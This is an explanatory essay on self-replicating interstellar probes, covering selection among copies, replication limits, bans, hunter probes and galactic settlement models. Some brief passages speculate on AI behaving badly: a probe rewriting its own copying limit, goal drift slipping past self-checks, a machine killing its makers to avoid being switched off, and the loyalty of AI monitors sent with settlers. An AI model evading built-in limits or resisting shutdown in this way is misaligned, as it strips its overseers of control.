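A population of machines evolves if its members vary, pass on their differences, and leave unequal numbers of descendants. Freitas expected little evolution in the first waves of probes. He assumed a mutation rate like that of living things, about one in a million per gene, and estimated that significant evolution would take a million generations, or a billion years. If probes met in pairs and combined their instructions, as animals combine genes in sexual reproduction, a thousand to ten thousand generations might be enough, and the probes could take that long to cross the galaxy.

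His first estimate follows a single line of descent, but a population of 100 billion probes with that mutation rate would produce any particular mutation about 100,000 times, and one occurrence near the front would be enough to matter. Safety therefore depends much more on error correction than on the small number of generations.

The economist Robin Hanson worked out what would happen if the copies did vary. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagined colonists who send out "seeds" to unclaimed stars, each of which goes to whoever arrives first. The number of new colonies that each colony founds, at the very edge of the expansion, is

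G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the stock of resources the colony has built up when it launches, C is the amount of resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. If G is greater than one, the colony has more resources than it needs to leave one successor. It could launch earlier with fewer resources, or aim for more distant stars and lose more seeds on the way. Colonies that do so move ahead of the others, and their descendants form the new front. This continues until G falls to one, when an average of one seed from each colony survives to found another. The front is then moving as fast as it can without dying out.

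A small difference in copying time can let a variant outcompete other probes. Suppose most probes spend 500 years copying and 50 years flying to the next star, while a rare variant launches a smaller batch after 400 years. After six hops, the variant is 600 years ahead, which is more than a generation, and its descendants reach every unclaimed star in their path first.

Colonists at such a front would value whatever kept them there. Hanson found that if the danger per light-year is constant, a million seeds that can travel twice as far at the same risk are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. If colonists who fell behind kept their ancestors' preferences, they would mostly hurry after the front instead of building anything lasting.

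Hanson explicitly assumed that the colonists' values vary or can change, that the colonies are free to act on those values, and that nobody can enforce property rights in empty systems. On a mailing list in April 1998, he conceded that it was not clear how much such replicators would mutate.

Coordination could also prevent the race. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that how our descendants behave at the frontier would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial period. But enforcement would be hard once the race had begun. In another post, Hanson argued that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

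Longer hops would give selection fewer generations to act. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops over many generations with a long-range plan that takes only a few. But that plan is not designed for maximum speed, so competition among the colonists could still push them toward a different strategy. Even Barlow's long hops would leave plenty of generations for a faster variant to outpace the others.

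### Could a mind check its own goals?

Hanson's argument depends on variation among the copies, which a replicating mind might be able to prevent. It could check each copy's goals before launch and scrap any copy whose goals differed from its own. Wiley expects a probe at least as intelligent as a person to easily recognize badly abnormal offspring.

The check would have to use the original goals, because a parent whose goals had shifted slightly would approve of offspring that shared the shift. Over thousands of generations, small changes, each acceptable to the generation before, could produce a mind that the first generation would have destroyed. Wiley argues that we should not expect runaway behavior from probes if we can't imagine it from a group of brilliant and wise humans. But human values change over the centuries, and 20,000 human generations is about half a million years, longer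 than our species has existed.

Checking the instructions also doesn't guarantee how a mind will behave, because two probes with identical instructions could act differently after learning different things at different stars. Ellery proposes putting the control system in read-only memory so that the probe cannot learn to depart from its program. Yet he also wants it to adapt to planetary systems its builders have never seen, which he says implies learning or evolution. He and Tipler would both let the builders radio improved designs to the probes, so the probes must accept some changes to their instructions. A forged or mistaken update could then affect every probe that received it, no matter how many memory stores each one had.

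A mind could probably prevent selection among its own copies if they all came from one design, checked themselves against a protected original, and had little freedom to change. But it would still have to compete with anyone else's probes. If those spread faster, they would take the empty stars however faithfully the first mind copied itself. A mind that expected this might decide to spread faster too, without any change in its goals.

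### Would a limit on copying survive?

Sagan and Newman thought the risk was so serious that no wise civilization would build such machines. As Wiley summarizes their 1983 reply to Tipler, they feared that mutated probes might destroy their makers' home world or multiply until they had turned all the matter in the galaxy into more probes.

After 150 unchecked doublings, one machine would become 2^150, or about 10^45, machines. If each weighed only a gram, they would together weigh about as much as the entire Milky Way, including its dark matter. Copies of Freitas's much heavier probe would reach that total mass after 107 doublings.

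Real probes would run short of material first. Freitas calculated that a moon 100 kilometers across could supply about 40,000 of his probes before its molybdenum ran out. Those probes would contain less than a ten-thousandth of the moon's mass. Most of the galaxy's ordinary matter is hydrogen and helium, which probes could use as fuel but not to build a drill or a computer. Unchecked probes would therefore leave most of the galaxy's mass alone, but they could use up the scarce elements in one system after another.

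Tipler answered that engineers can limit replication by design. Wiley suggests that a checksum might be enough. A checksum is a number calculated from the complete instructions, and it almost always changes if any of them change. A factory would not start if the number was wrong, so the mutant would not reproduce.

Wiley also notes that a human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, around 100,000 times the number of copies needed to put a probe at every star. He concludes that the risk of a cancerous probe arising anywhere in the galaxy should be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer. This assumes that building a probe is at least as safe as dividing a cell. Wiley expects engineers to do much better, but nobody has built a self-replicating probe or measured how often copying one goes wrong. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that a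 runaway probe could spread to another star, whereas a cancer dies with its patient.

Ellery proposes capping the number of replications, much as the Hayflick limit caps how often a human cell can divide. How well a cap lasts depends on what it restricts. If each probe may make only ten copies at a star, a variant that made a thousand would gain little at the front of the expansion, as long as enough of the ten survived the journey. Selection for the variant would be weak there, but behind the front it could still use up what the others had left. If all probes must stop after a set number of generations, a variant that ignored the rule would have no competition for the stars beyond the stopping point.

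A generation counter is also hard to protect. It has to change with every copy, so a probe can't check it just by comparing it with the original. If the counter stuck, the probes would otherwise work normally but could keep copying themselves without limit. Engineers could instead limit copying physically by making each copy require a part that the probes can't manufacture. This would suit a small expedition, but to fill the galaxy with one probe at each star, the first probes would have to carry 100 billion of these parts, one for every later copy.

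For a limit written into the instructions, let q be the chance that a copy loses it and still works. The chance that this never happens among 100 billion copies is about

e^(−10^11 × q)

For this to be 99 percent, q has to be no higher than 10^-13. In the worked example, a vote among five sets of instructions meets that standard, because it leaves an average of slightly fewer than 10^-13 wrong bits per copy, and most wrong bits would not affect the limit. A limit could therefore survive random copying errors if the faults are independent. It might not survive in a probe that was intelligent enough to rewrite its own instructions and saw a reason to do so. Another builder could also send out probes with no limit, and these could spread to every star that the limited probes had left empty.

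## Is one expansionist enough, and could others stop it?

A builder can limit its own probes but not anyone else's. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), all that is needed is "for one civilization to decide to send out probes." The galaxy would still fill with probes even if every other civilization stayed at home. Any law, custom, fear or other restraint meant to prevent this has to work on everyone who could launch them.

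### The odds that nobody does it

Suppose that N civilizations become able to launch self-replicating probes, and that each has the same chance p of expanding, whatever the others do. The chance that none of them expands is

(1 − p)^N

With 1,000 civilizations and a 1 percent chance for each, that comes to about 0.004 percent. The result is very sensitive to both numbers, as these chances that nobody expands show:

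| Chance that each expands | 4 civilizations | 100 civilizations | 1,000 civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 96% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 66% | 0.003% | practically zero |

Nobody knows how many advanced civilizations the Milky Way has. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) cites a conservative estimate of between one and about a hundred, and an optimistic one of about 42,000. With 42,000, each civilization's chance of expanding would have to be below one in 60,000 for there to be at least an even chance that none did.

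Wiley turned the same reasoning into an estimate of how many probes should be in our solar system now. He multiplied the number of societies that have ever existed by the fraction that send probes, the number of missions each sends and the fraction of the galaxy each mission reaches. His lowest values are 100,000 societies, a tenth of them sending one mission each, and each mission reaching 1 percent of the galaxy. That gives 100 probes, and his highest values give 100 billion.

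The figure of one tenth is a guess, though Wiley thought the technology's advantages were too significant to ignore. If he had kept his other low values but assumed that fewer than one society in 1,000 sends probes, he would have expected less than one probe here. He also counted each colony as a separate society, although colonies of a single species might well inherit the same reasons for staying put.

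### Causes that would restrain everyone

That last problem affects the formula too, because it assumes that the civilizations' choices are independent. Suppose instead that there is a chance c that some shared cause restrains them all. The chance that nobody expands is then

c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)^N

If c is 10 percent, the chance of no expansionist is at least 10 percent, even with a billion civilizations. The cause doesn't have to make expansion impossible. If it cut each civilization's chance of expanding to one in a million, 1,000 civilizations would have a 99.9 percent chance of producing no expansionist.

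To do this, a cause would have to affect every species at every date, before its first launch and regardless of what it wanted. A law of nature could meet those conditions. Drake (1985) discussed the suggestion that particles about a centimeter across drift between the stars and would destroy any ship traveling at a few percent of the speed of light, but noted that studies of meteors don't support it, at least for the inner solar system. Such particles would also be less dangerous to slow ships, since collision energy grows with the square of the speed. At 0.0003c, the speed of Tipler's probe, the energy would be 10,000 times smaller than at 0.03c.

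The energy needed to launch a probe could hold back every civilization only if none ever became able to supply it. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) put the output of a sunlike star at about 4 × 10^26 watts, some 40 trillion times the power that humanity generates. With perfect efficiency, a millionth of that output could bring ten million tons, about the weight of Freitas's probe, to a tenth of the speed of light in a little over three hours. The energy required might be prohibitive for a civilization that never gets beyond its home planet's supply, but not for one that collects even a tiny share of its star's light.

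Self-destruction could be universal if the technology needed for starflight always brings something deadly. But to prevent expansion, it would have to happen before the first launch, and Wiley expected self-replicating probes to be feasible within 200 to 500 years of a species' technological rise. Living colonists also become harder to wipe out as they spread. Wright and colleagues point out that a self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars could repopulate Earth, and that an expansion continues as long as colonies usually launch new ships more often than they die out.

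Another proposal is that growth causes collapse. If a civilization's use of resources grows by 1 percent a year and the volume of its territory has to grow at the same rate, the territory's edge would have to move faster than light once it was more than 300 light-years from home. Wright and colleagues accept that exponential growth must end, but see no reason why reaching the limit should destroy every colony instead of slowing their growth. Colonies light-years apart don't share an economy whose collapse could destroy them all.

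Physics and very early self-destruction therefore remain possible shared causes, and cost is a weaker one. There is little direct evidence for any of them, so the 10 percent in the example could easily be too high or too low.

### Why culture is a poor candidate

A preference against expansion cannot explain why no species has overrun the galaxy, because, as Hart argued, every species would have to share it at all times. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin, who called the puzzle the "Great Silence" in 1983, argued that species would differ unless something forced them to conform.

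William Newman and Carl Sagan suggested that advanced cultures stop their populations growing and so have less reason to expand. Brin was impatient with this idea, writing in *Xenology* that such optimists "have tried to make excuses for extraterrestrials." Wright and colleagues objected that colony ships could never carry enough people to relieve crowding, so anyone who launched one would have some other reason, which a civilization with a stable population might share. In their model, slow ships fill the galaxy if each colony sends one every 10,000 years.

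Wright and colleagues named this mistake the "monocultural fallacy", the error of taking an explanation that could plausibly apply to one culture of one species and applying it to every culture of every species throughout the galaxy's history. Even a single species has many cultures. They observe that Europeans before the fifteenth century had little inclination to settle across the Atlantic, yet small groups of them did so twice.

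Distance makes uniformity even less likely. People who live a thousand light-years apart can't hold a conversation, let alone enforce each other's customs. Wright and colleagues expect colonies to become separate civilizations once a message between them takes a large part of a lifetime, or longer than their cultures take to change. A species that had spread across the galaxy would then have no common policy.

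Wright and colleagues say that defending a cultural explanation by supposing that very few spacefaring species ever arose concedes Hart's main point, that intelligent life is rare. That is a fair reply about aliens, but the cultural explanation could still be right. With only four civilizations, ordinary reluctance to expand could easily explain why none has spread across the galaxy.

### Would wise civilizations hold back?

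The same facts might also lead different cultures to the same conclusion. Sagan and Newman relied on this when they expected prudent civilizations to fear runaway probes, and so neither build self-replicating probes nor let others build them. Limits built into the copying process would weaken this fear, but only in civilizations that trusted those limits.

Wiley thought the two sides were imagining different machines. Sagan and Newman pictured a civilization slightly ahead of ours that recklessly adds self-replication to an otherwise simple probe. Tipler's supporters pictured a far more advanced civilization building brilliant machines for peaceful exploration. Wiley set aside a third case, the deliberate release of a runaway probe, because neither side was arguing about it.

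Preventing this, though, means stopping reckless and malicious builders, who could exist even if most civilizations are as wise as Sagan and Newman hoped. Their argument also has the awkward implication that the more damage one runaway machine can do to the galaxy, the less other civilizations protect themselves by declining to build one.

In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) doubts that a galactic moratorium would hold, because once technology is good enough, a very small number of individuals in a single civilization could build a fleet of probes illegally. A prudent majority is therefore not enough to restrain a civilization. We still shouldn't use the number of individuals as N in the formula, since people on one planet live under the same police.

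In Scientific American in 2024, the astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argued that people expect aliens to expand because evolution on Earth rewarded organisms that survived and multiplied. Machines that succeed biological species would not evolve by natural selection, so they "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all." They might spend a billion years in quiet contemplation. In *If Aliens Exist, Here's How We'll Find Them*, Rees and Livio also suggest that Darwinian evolution may be near its end while the technological evolution of intelligent beings is only beginning.

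This is a good reason to lower p. A machine that never copies itself has no rivals among its offspring, so only its own goals could lead it to expand. But "need not" allows exceptions, and if 1,000 such machines exist, each one's chance of expanding must be below about 0.07 percent to give even odds that none of them expands. Selection would also return once any of them made copies that varied, because the copies found elsewhere would be the ones that spread.

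*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, considers what follows if artificial intelligence tends to kill the species that builds it. It argues that machines aggressive enough to destroy their makers are unlikely to be entirely passive afterward. It prefers one of two other explanations for the Fermi paradox, either that the machines and their makers both perish or that humans are the first species in the galaxy to get this far. The inference from killing to expanding is weaker than it looks, since a machine might kill its makers to avoid being switched off and have no interest in other stars. But the post is right that the death of the makers doesn't explain the paradox if the machines survive and can launch spacecraft.

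In *Capturing the cosmos*, an essay in *Aeon*, the physicist Jay Olson considers it possible but not very likely that a superintelligent machine would launch probes to take resources, which help with almost any sufficiently long-term goal. He expects that telling a machine to stay within a small region would be much easier than telling it to make everyone happy. He thinks people would launch probes for the sense of purpose that such a large project could give them.

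### A ban that lapses once

Olson imagines that nearly everyone on Earth agrees humanity must not expand into the cosmos. This view prevails for a thousand years, then loses favor just long enough for someone to launch one probe. He says the outcome for the cosmos is the same as if the agreement had never existed.

The same formula applies to a ban, with centuries in place of civilizations. If the ban has a 1 percent chance of lapsing each century, it has a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000. Its chance of lasting 100,000 years is 0.004 percent, the same as the chance that none of 1,000 civilizations expands if each has a 1 percent chance of doing so.

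Enforcement could improve. If the risk of the ban lapsing started at 1 percent per century and halved every century, the chance that it never lapsed would be about 98 percent. People would have to keep up that level of attention for as long as anyone could launch, or until they had made a launch impossible.

A temporary ban could still matter more than Olson allows, by changing what fills the galaxy. A thousand-year delay would hardly reduce the number of stars reached, because the spread would take millions of years. But the people who launched when the ban ended might be wiser or crueler than those who would have launched at the start, and their probes would carry different instructions.

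If anyone broke a ban on expansion, Olson expects it would be a small, secretive group rather than a government. Any plan for the whole cosmos would have more opponents than supporters, and opponents could easily infiltrate or sabotage a large public project. He imagines a charismatic leader with followers in key positions at a few companies, using technology that anyone can buy by then. He admits that nobody can put a probability on this. Enforcing a ban would mean detecting such a group, which would be much harder than detecting a national space program.

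### Guards that have to spread everywhere

Olson's more practical way of keeping the cosmos empty is for opponents of expansion to spread their own self-replicating probes through it. These probes would use as little material as possible and do nothing except keep others from gaining a foothold.

The guards would have to reach every place they were meant to protect before the machines they were guarding against, which would set off a competition over launch speed. They would need the same factories, faithful copying and millions of years of reliable operation as those machines. They would also be expansionists, even though they left most of what they took unused. Olson concludes that anyone with a strong enough opinion about the fate of the cosmos, even someone who opposes all expansion, has to adopt some form of it.

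The outcome depends on what the guards prevent. If they stop only self-replicating probes, life could still arise on new worlds, and a species could evolve, build cities and explore its own planetary system. If they keep anyone from ever using a planet, the galaxy might end up as lifeless as it would have under the expansion their builders feared. A guard would also already have the tools to start using the resources around it if its instructions changed.

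Wright and colleagues raise a similar problem in discussing berserkers, the machines in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction that roam the galaxy destroying life. Berserkers that never improved would eventually meet colonies whose technology had advanced for millions of years since the machines set out. If they improved and completed their task, they would themselves be a spacefaring intelligence occupying the whole galaxy. Guards will likewise fail unless they can adapt, in which case they will rule the galaxy.

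### Probes that hunt probes

Stopping the expansion would take less effort if some probes turned on the others. Probes need metal and electronics, and another probe is a richer source of both than an asteroid. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that mutant probes would start consuming the rest and so hold back the expansion.

Forgan tested this idea with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. He placed 500 stars at random in a ring between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the galaxy's center and linked them into a network along which probes could travel. At each star, leaving out the traffic between stars, the number of prey R and the number of predators P change at the rates

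dR/dt = b_R × R × (1 − R/K) − d_R × R × P

dP/dt = b_P × P × R − d_P × P

The prey multiply at rate b_R until they approach K, the largest population the star's resources can support, and predators eat them at rate d_R. The predators multiply at rate b_P when they find prey, and die at rate d_P. Forgan started with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators at one star and let them spread.

In the simplest runs, the two populations rise and fall in turn about every nine million years, then settle. The prey population, R, settles at d_P/b_P, which with Forgan's values is 1,000 probes at each star, alongside about 430 predators. Without predators there would be 20,000 prey at each star, so predators remove 95 percent of them but still leave some in every system. When Forgan let the stars differ in resources or traffic, the populations kept fluctuating, but many prey survived. He concluded that predators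 can't explain why we see no probes.

The numbers come from his choice of rates, which nobody can measure. If the hunters lived a thousand times longer, they would leave only about one prey probe at each star. The equations become unreliable at such low numbers because a star can't have half a probe. In reality the prey there might die out, the hunters would starve, and new prey could arrive from the next star.

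Chen and colleagues found a more basic problem with the model. Forgan's predators can live only on other probes, but a mutant descended from a machine that mines asteroids would probably still be able to mine. When Chen and colleagues added a term for this, they found that the predators drive the original probes to extinction as long as mining lets the predators multiply faster than they die. The predator population then grows about as fast as the original probes would have grown without predators, so self-replicating machines still fill the galaxy.

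This result means that anyone designing hunters faces a difficult choice. Hunters that can eat only probes will starve as they succeed, so some probes may survive and multiply again. Letting the hunters mine as well would keep them from starving but make them another expansionist.

Hunters also have to catch the front. Wiley points out that animals can hunt because their prey rests and feeds instead of always running outward. Probes at the front keep moving away, and a hunter has to stop and build copies just as they do. A hunter that arises by mutation on one side of the expansion is also far from the other side. Purpose-built hunters would do better, because their makers could give them faster engines and launch them in every direction. If the probes had a 10,000-year head start and their front advanced at 0.009c, hunters whose front moved 10 percent faster would overtake them after 100,000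 years, about 1,000 light-years from home.

### Agreement at the speed of light

If there were many civilizations, they could try to agree on a ban and punish anyone who broke it. But a message from Earth would take about 76,000 years to reach the far edge of the galaxy, and a reply would take just as long. By then, the people who sent the message and the government they represented would probably no longer exist.

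Even if they had somehow agreed, a settlement 1,000 light-years from the nearest enforcers could release self-replicating probes. The news would take 1,000 years to reach the enforcers, and a fleet traveling at 0.1c would take another 10,000 to arrive. By then, an expansion advancing at 0.009c would have spread about 100 light-years, across a region containing some 15,000 stars. To stop it early, enforcers would have to be nearby from the start, which means stationing them throughout the galaxy.

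In a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Sharmake proposed a way around the delay. Very capable minds might cooperate without exchanging messages by predicting what the others want, an idea called acausal trade. Two civilizations could each hold back because each predicted that the other would hold back if it did. This could help among minds that reason alike and can model one another accurately. It would not restrain a civilization that was bad at such predictions or didn't care about them, and one such civilization would be enough.

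### Does every settlement add to the danger?

In the post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) argues that spreading to other stars protects humanity from local disasters but exposes it to disasters that can spread between stars. His examples include self-replicating weapons and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Every independent settlement is another place where somebody could start such a disaster, by accident or on purpose. Stone thinks somebody almost certainly will start one, given enough settlements and enough time.

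He therefore wants to ban interstellar travel until there is a way to govern the settlements. The governing system would have to travel ahead of the settlers or with them, identify every way a galactic disaster could happen, monitor everything that might lead to one, and be impossible to overthrow.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied with a simple model of the tradeoff. In it, each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. With one planet, humanity's risk of extinction is about 10 percent per century. With two, it falls to about 1 percent because one can resettle the other, and with six, to about seven in a million. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection. At a million planets, the risk is 63 percent per century.

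Ord chose the numbers only to illustrate the effect. For 100 billion settlements to have a combined risk of 1 percent per century, each one's risk could be no more than one in ten trillion per century. A limit on copying had to meet the same standard in a galaxy of 100 billion probes. He suggested that most settlements might not need the ability to cause such a disaster. Some could have no inhabitants, and others could have people who use simple technology or live inside virtual worlds that machines maintain. He also doubted that adding people increases the danger in the same way as adding settlements, since a well-governed star system can restrain its most reckless citizen.

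Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, doubted that self-replicating machines belonged on Stone's list. He pointed out that a passage Stone had quoted describes probes that kill young civilizations before they have advanced technology. An established civilization could watch for hostile machines and destroy them before they became too strong. Finnveden also thought defense might have the advantage in space, because a distant attacker has to aim a narrow beam or a fast projectile precisely, and the defender can keep moving the target unpredictably. He wasn't very confident of this, and such an advantage wouldn't help against vacuum decay, if anyone can cause it.

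Stone thinks attackers will always win eventually, with weapons that redesign themselves to defeat any defenses they find. If he is right, an expansionist can take settled systems as well as empty ones, but others could also drive it out of systems it has taken. If Finnveden is right, settled systems are fairly safe, but so is an expansionist that has already fortified its own. Strong defenses don't protect empty stars or worlds with life but no technology, because nobody there can use them.

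Aviel Parrack, who had long opposed a galactic government because it might become a tyranny, was troubled that strong defenses could also protect a settlement that became monstrous. Others might send ships to fight a just war, he wrote, and find that they could do nothing.

Buck, another participant, thought people would find a way to enforce laws, for instance by sending artificial intelligences with the settlers to stop them from breaking the rules. This avoids the delay of governing from Earth because the enforcers travel with the settlers. Every ship would need a monitor that stayed loyal for as long as the settlement lasted. A civilization can arrange that most easily while all its launch sites are still around one star. If a single ship leaves without a monitor, its descendants can settle beyond the reach of the law, and monitors from Earth could not stop a launch by another civilization.

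## What could stall the spread or leave gaps in it?

Even unopposed, an expansion could move slowly, miss some stars or die out. Most models of how this might happen were designed for living settlers, so some of their assumptions don't apply to machines.

### Settlers who wander

William Newman and Carl Sagan got some of the longest estimates for settling the galaxy by treating settlement as diffusion, or spread by random moves. *Galactic Civilizations* (Newman and Sagan, 1978), the report that became their 1981 paper, explains this with a drunkard who staggers from lamppost to lamppost and is as likely to go left as right. After n moves, he is typically only about √n lampposts from where he started. A probe that always flew outward would cross the galaxy in 20,000 hops of five light-years, while one that chose a random direction for each hop would need about 400 million hops.

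A growing population does better than a single drunkard because newly settled worlds fill up and supply more emigrants at the edge. Biologists had already used this mathematics for muskrats, which spread through central Europe after their introduction there in 1905. If the population grows at a rate γ per year, the front reaches a steady speed

u = 2 × √(γD)

where D measures how quickly individuals wander. If each person has a chance ε per year of moving to a star L light-years away in a random direction, then

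D = ε × L² / 6

The speed of the ships doesn't appear, because people spend far longer on each world than they do in flight.

Newman and Sagan's much longer times come mainly from slow growth rather than from the random directions of travel. With the values Jones used, the formula for random travel gives a front speed of 0.0018c, close to the 0.0016c of his simulated colonists, who headed for sites with room. Newman and Sagan also assumed that emigration rises steeply with crowding, so a thinly populated frontier world sends out hardly anyone.

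By one calculation, settlers from the nearest independent civilization would take 30 million years to reach Earth if their population grew slowly, and 13 billion years if it didn't grow at all. Without growth, the same number of people spread ever more thinly and the front keeps slowing down. In the simplest version of the model where emigration depends on crowding, going twice as far takes 32 times as long.

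Newman and Sagan expected slow growth because of an argument by the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner. At 2 percent growth a year, humanity would fill every habitable planet within about 160 light-years as densely as Earth was in the 1970s in only 500 years, even if its frontier advanced at the speed of light. After that, its growth rate would have to fall. Newman and Sagan added that people who had conquered aging would need even stricter birth control and might avoid anything as dangerous as starflight.

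But von Hoerner's limit applies to worlds that are already full. The colonies at the front are new, so they could grow quickly for centuries without becoming crowded. Diffusion is as slow as Newman and Sagan calculated only if people limit their numbers even where they have plenty of room.

### Growth that uses everything up

In 2009, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed a "sustainability solution" to the Fermi paradox, in which civilizations that expand rapidly exhaust their resources and collapse, leaving only those that expand slowly. According to Wiley, they cited the Kung San of the Kalahari as evidence that a society can keep to slow growth. Wiley thought the example supported the opposite conclusion, because fast-growing societies took over most of the Earth.

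Haqq-Misra and Baum relied partly on Colin McInnes, who had calculated the 300-light-year limit on exponential growth for a front moving at the speed of light. Wiley recalculated the limit for a front moving at 0.05c and got 15 light-years, within which there are only 52 stars. The civilization would reach that limit after 7,000 years instead of 8,000. At 0.01c, the limit is three light-years, less than the distance to the nearest star.

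A civilization therefore has to control its growth before it leaves home or very soon afterward. Wiley used this to argue against the sustainability solution, because people who had learned to live within their limits at home could then expand steadily without collapsing. McInnes himself described a civilization that restricts growth on its crowded worlds but allows it at the frontier, and found that it would fill the galaxy in a few million years.

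Wiley also doubted that a collapse could spread from star to star. He estimated the "interstellar transportation bandwidth", the number of people who can move from one system to another in a given time. A ship like Daedalus needs about 20 years to collect its fuel. If it carried 200 colonists and successive ships went to four neighboring systems in turn, each neighbor would receive an average of 50 people every 20 years. He admitted this figure seemed almost unbelievably low, but even a thousand times as many immigrants would hardly overwhelm a planet of billions.

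In the account Wiley follows, the people of Easter Island cut down so many trees that they could no longer build ocean-going canoes, and their collapse didn't spread to other Polynesian islands. He expected space colonies to fail separately too. If each of ten colonies independently has an even chance of dying before it launches a ship, the chance that all ten die first is about one in a thousand. Unsustainable growth could stop an expansion if it destroyed the civilization before its first launch, but it becomes less likely to stop it as the colonies multiply.

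### Colonies that lose interest

A colony can also survive but send no one further. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, assumed that ships have a maximum range and that colonies are too far apart to share a culture. Each new colony either becomes a colonizer, with probability P, or never launches a ship. This makes settlement a problem in percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid spreads through a porous material.

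According to Wiley, Landis thought a typical star would have about five others within reach. The settlers came from one of them, so a colonizing world can settle four more. On average, 4P of those will become colonizers in turn, and the expansion can continue indefinitely only if 4P is greater than one. Starting from one colonizing world with four empty stars in reach, and ignoring competition for the same star, the results are:

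| P | New colonizers per colonizer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Ends after about 7 colonies on average |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Ends after 20 colonies on average |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 43% chance of ending |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9% chance of ending |

In reality, two colonizers can often reach the same stars, which raises the threshold. On a cubic grid, where each site has six neighbors, P has to exceed about 0.31. Landis used a grid like this for his example and set P at 1/3, just above the threshold, where he expected both the filled and the empty regions to become arbitrarily large. When P is well above the threshold, the voids are small. Nobody knows the real value of P, so the example shows that large voids are possible but not that they are likely.

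A star stays empty if no star within reach has a colony that sends out ships. If it has five neighbors, all colonized, and each colony has a probability P = 1/3 of sending out ships, the chance that none of them does is (2/3)^5, or about 13 percent. At P = 0.9, the chance is one in 100,000. Longer range also makes gaps rarer, because a ship that can fly twice as far can reach about eight times as many stars. With 40 neighbors instead of five, the chance that none sends out ships is about one in 11 million, even at P = 1/3.

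Wiley's main objection to Landis's model was that its colonies live forever and never switch between colonizing and not colonizing. When he ran the model on a cubic grid with P at 1/3, the expansion halted inside a shell of colonies that had stopped launching ships. He then gave colonies a limited lifetime, and some deaths opened holes in the shell that let the trapped colonizers out. Giving each colony a 1 percent chance per time step of switching also broke the shell, and the two changes together filled the grid fastest. If colonies die too soon, however, the entire civilization can die out before it fills the gaps.

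Other simulations produce voids of different sizes. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) describes work by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman in which ships traveling at 0.01c fill the galaxy in under 50 million years. It reports that the largest void inside the settled region was about 30 light-years across, enough space for some 50 stars. A more general percolation model from Kinouchi and coauthors (2018) produces large voids and slow growth. They suggest that, if we live in such a void, searching for civilizations near the Sun may be the wrong strategy.

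### Mortal settlements on moving stars

Stars drift past one another at about 30 kilometers a second, a motion that Landis's model leaves out. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) includes it and assumes that only a fraction f of star systems are worth settling. The title refers to Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which a world that looks habitable turns out to be impossible to settle.

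If the stars didn't move, settlers could spread freely only if the average distance to the fourth-nearest suitable system was within their ships' range. Near the Sun, a range of ten light-years would be enough if at least 38 percent of systems were suitable. With far fewer suitable systems, the settlers could reach only a small group of them.

The motion of stars restarts a stalled spread, because new systems drift into range and settled stars carry their inhabitants to new regions. The fastest stars travel at about 100 kilometers a second and would cross 100,000 light-years in 300 million years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues therefore take that as the upper limit on the crossing time, no matter how slow the ships are, how short their range is or how rare suitable systems are.

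They also found that for the galaxy not to fill in ten billion years, settlements would have to wait more than 270 million years for each chance to found another. Even if every system were suitable, waits that long would require ships with a range of less than 0.071 light-years, about one-sixtieth of the distance to the nearest star. Short range and scarce worlds can slow an expansion, but they are very unlikely to delay it for the age of the galaxy.

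Lasting gaps appear when settlements die. In this model, a settlement dies when it permanently stops launching ships, whether because its people are extinct, have run out of resources or have lost interest. If a settlement needs T_l years to send a ship to another suitable system and survives for T_s years, the share of suitable systems that are occupied levels off at

X = 1 − T_l / T_s

If settlements last twice as long as they take to found another, half the suitable systems are occupied at any time. If most settlements die before founding another, the whole civilization dies out.

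Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues checked this with 117 simulations of 10,000 suitable systems each, using ships that traveled at 0.01c and had a range of ten light-years. They found an exception where suitable systems happened to lie close together. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years but took an average of 210,000 years to found another, so under the formula none should have survived. Clusters separated by large empty regions survived anyway, because neighbors within them kept resettling one another.

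### How long could settlers have missed Earth?

Hart thought that if settlers had ever come to Earth and left, others would have come and stayed. But if settlements eventually die out, nobody stays permanently, and Earth could be between settlements or in a region that settlers seldom reach.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculated the chance that nobody had settled here for at least a million years, a period they chose because of the length of their simulations. If 3 percent of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years, the chance is about 10 percent, even though, by their formula, roughly two-thirds of the suitable systems are settled. In a simulation where a few clusters of tens of systems persisted, the chance was about 89 percent.

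Much longer gaps are harder to explain. For settlements spread evenly through space, the chance that a suitable system stays empty for t years is

e^(−t × X / T_l)

In the 3 percent example, T_l is about 345,000 years, so the chance of a gap of five million years is about one in 13,000. For that chance to be one in two, settlements would have to last only about 5 percent longer than it takes them to found another. If they lasted slightly less, they would die out everywhere, and if they lasted much longer, they would probably have reached us. Clusters make long gaps more likely than this formula suggests, but the simulations didn't run long enough to show by how much.

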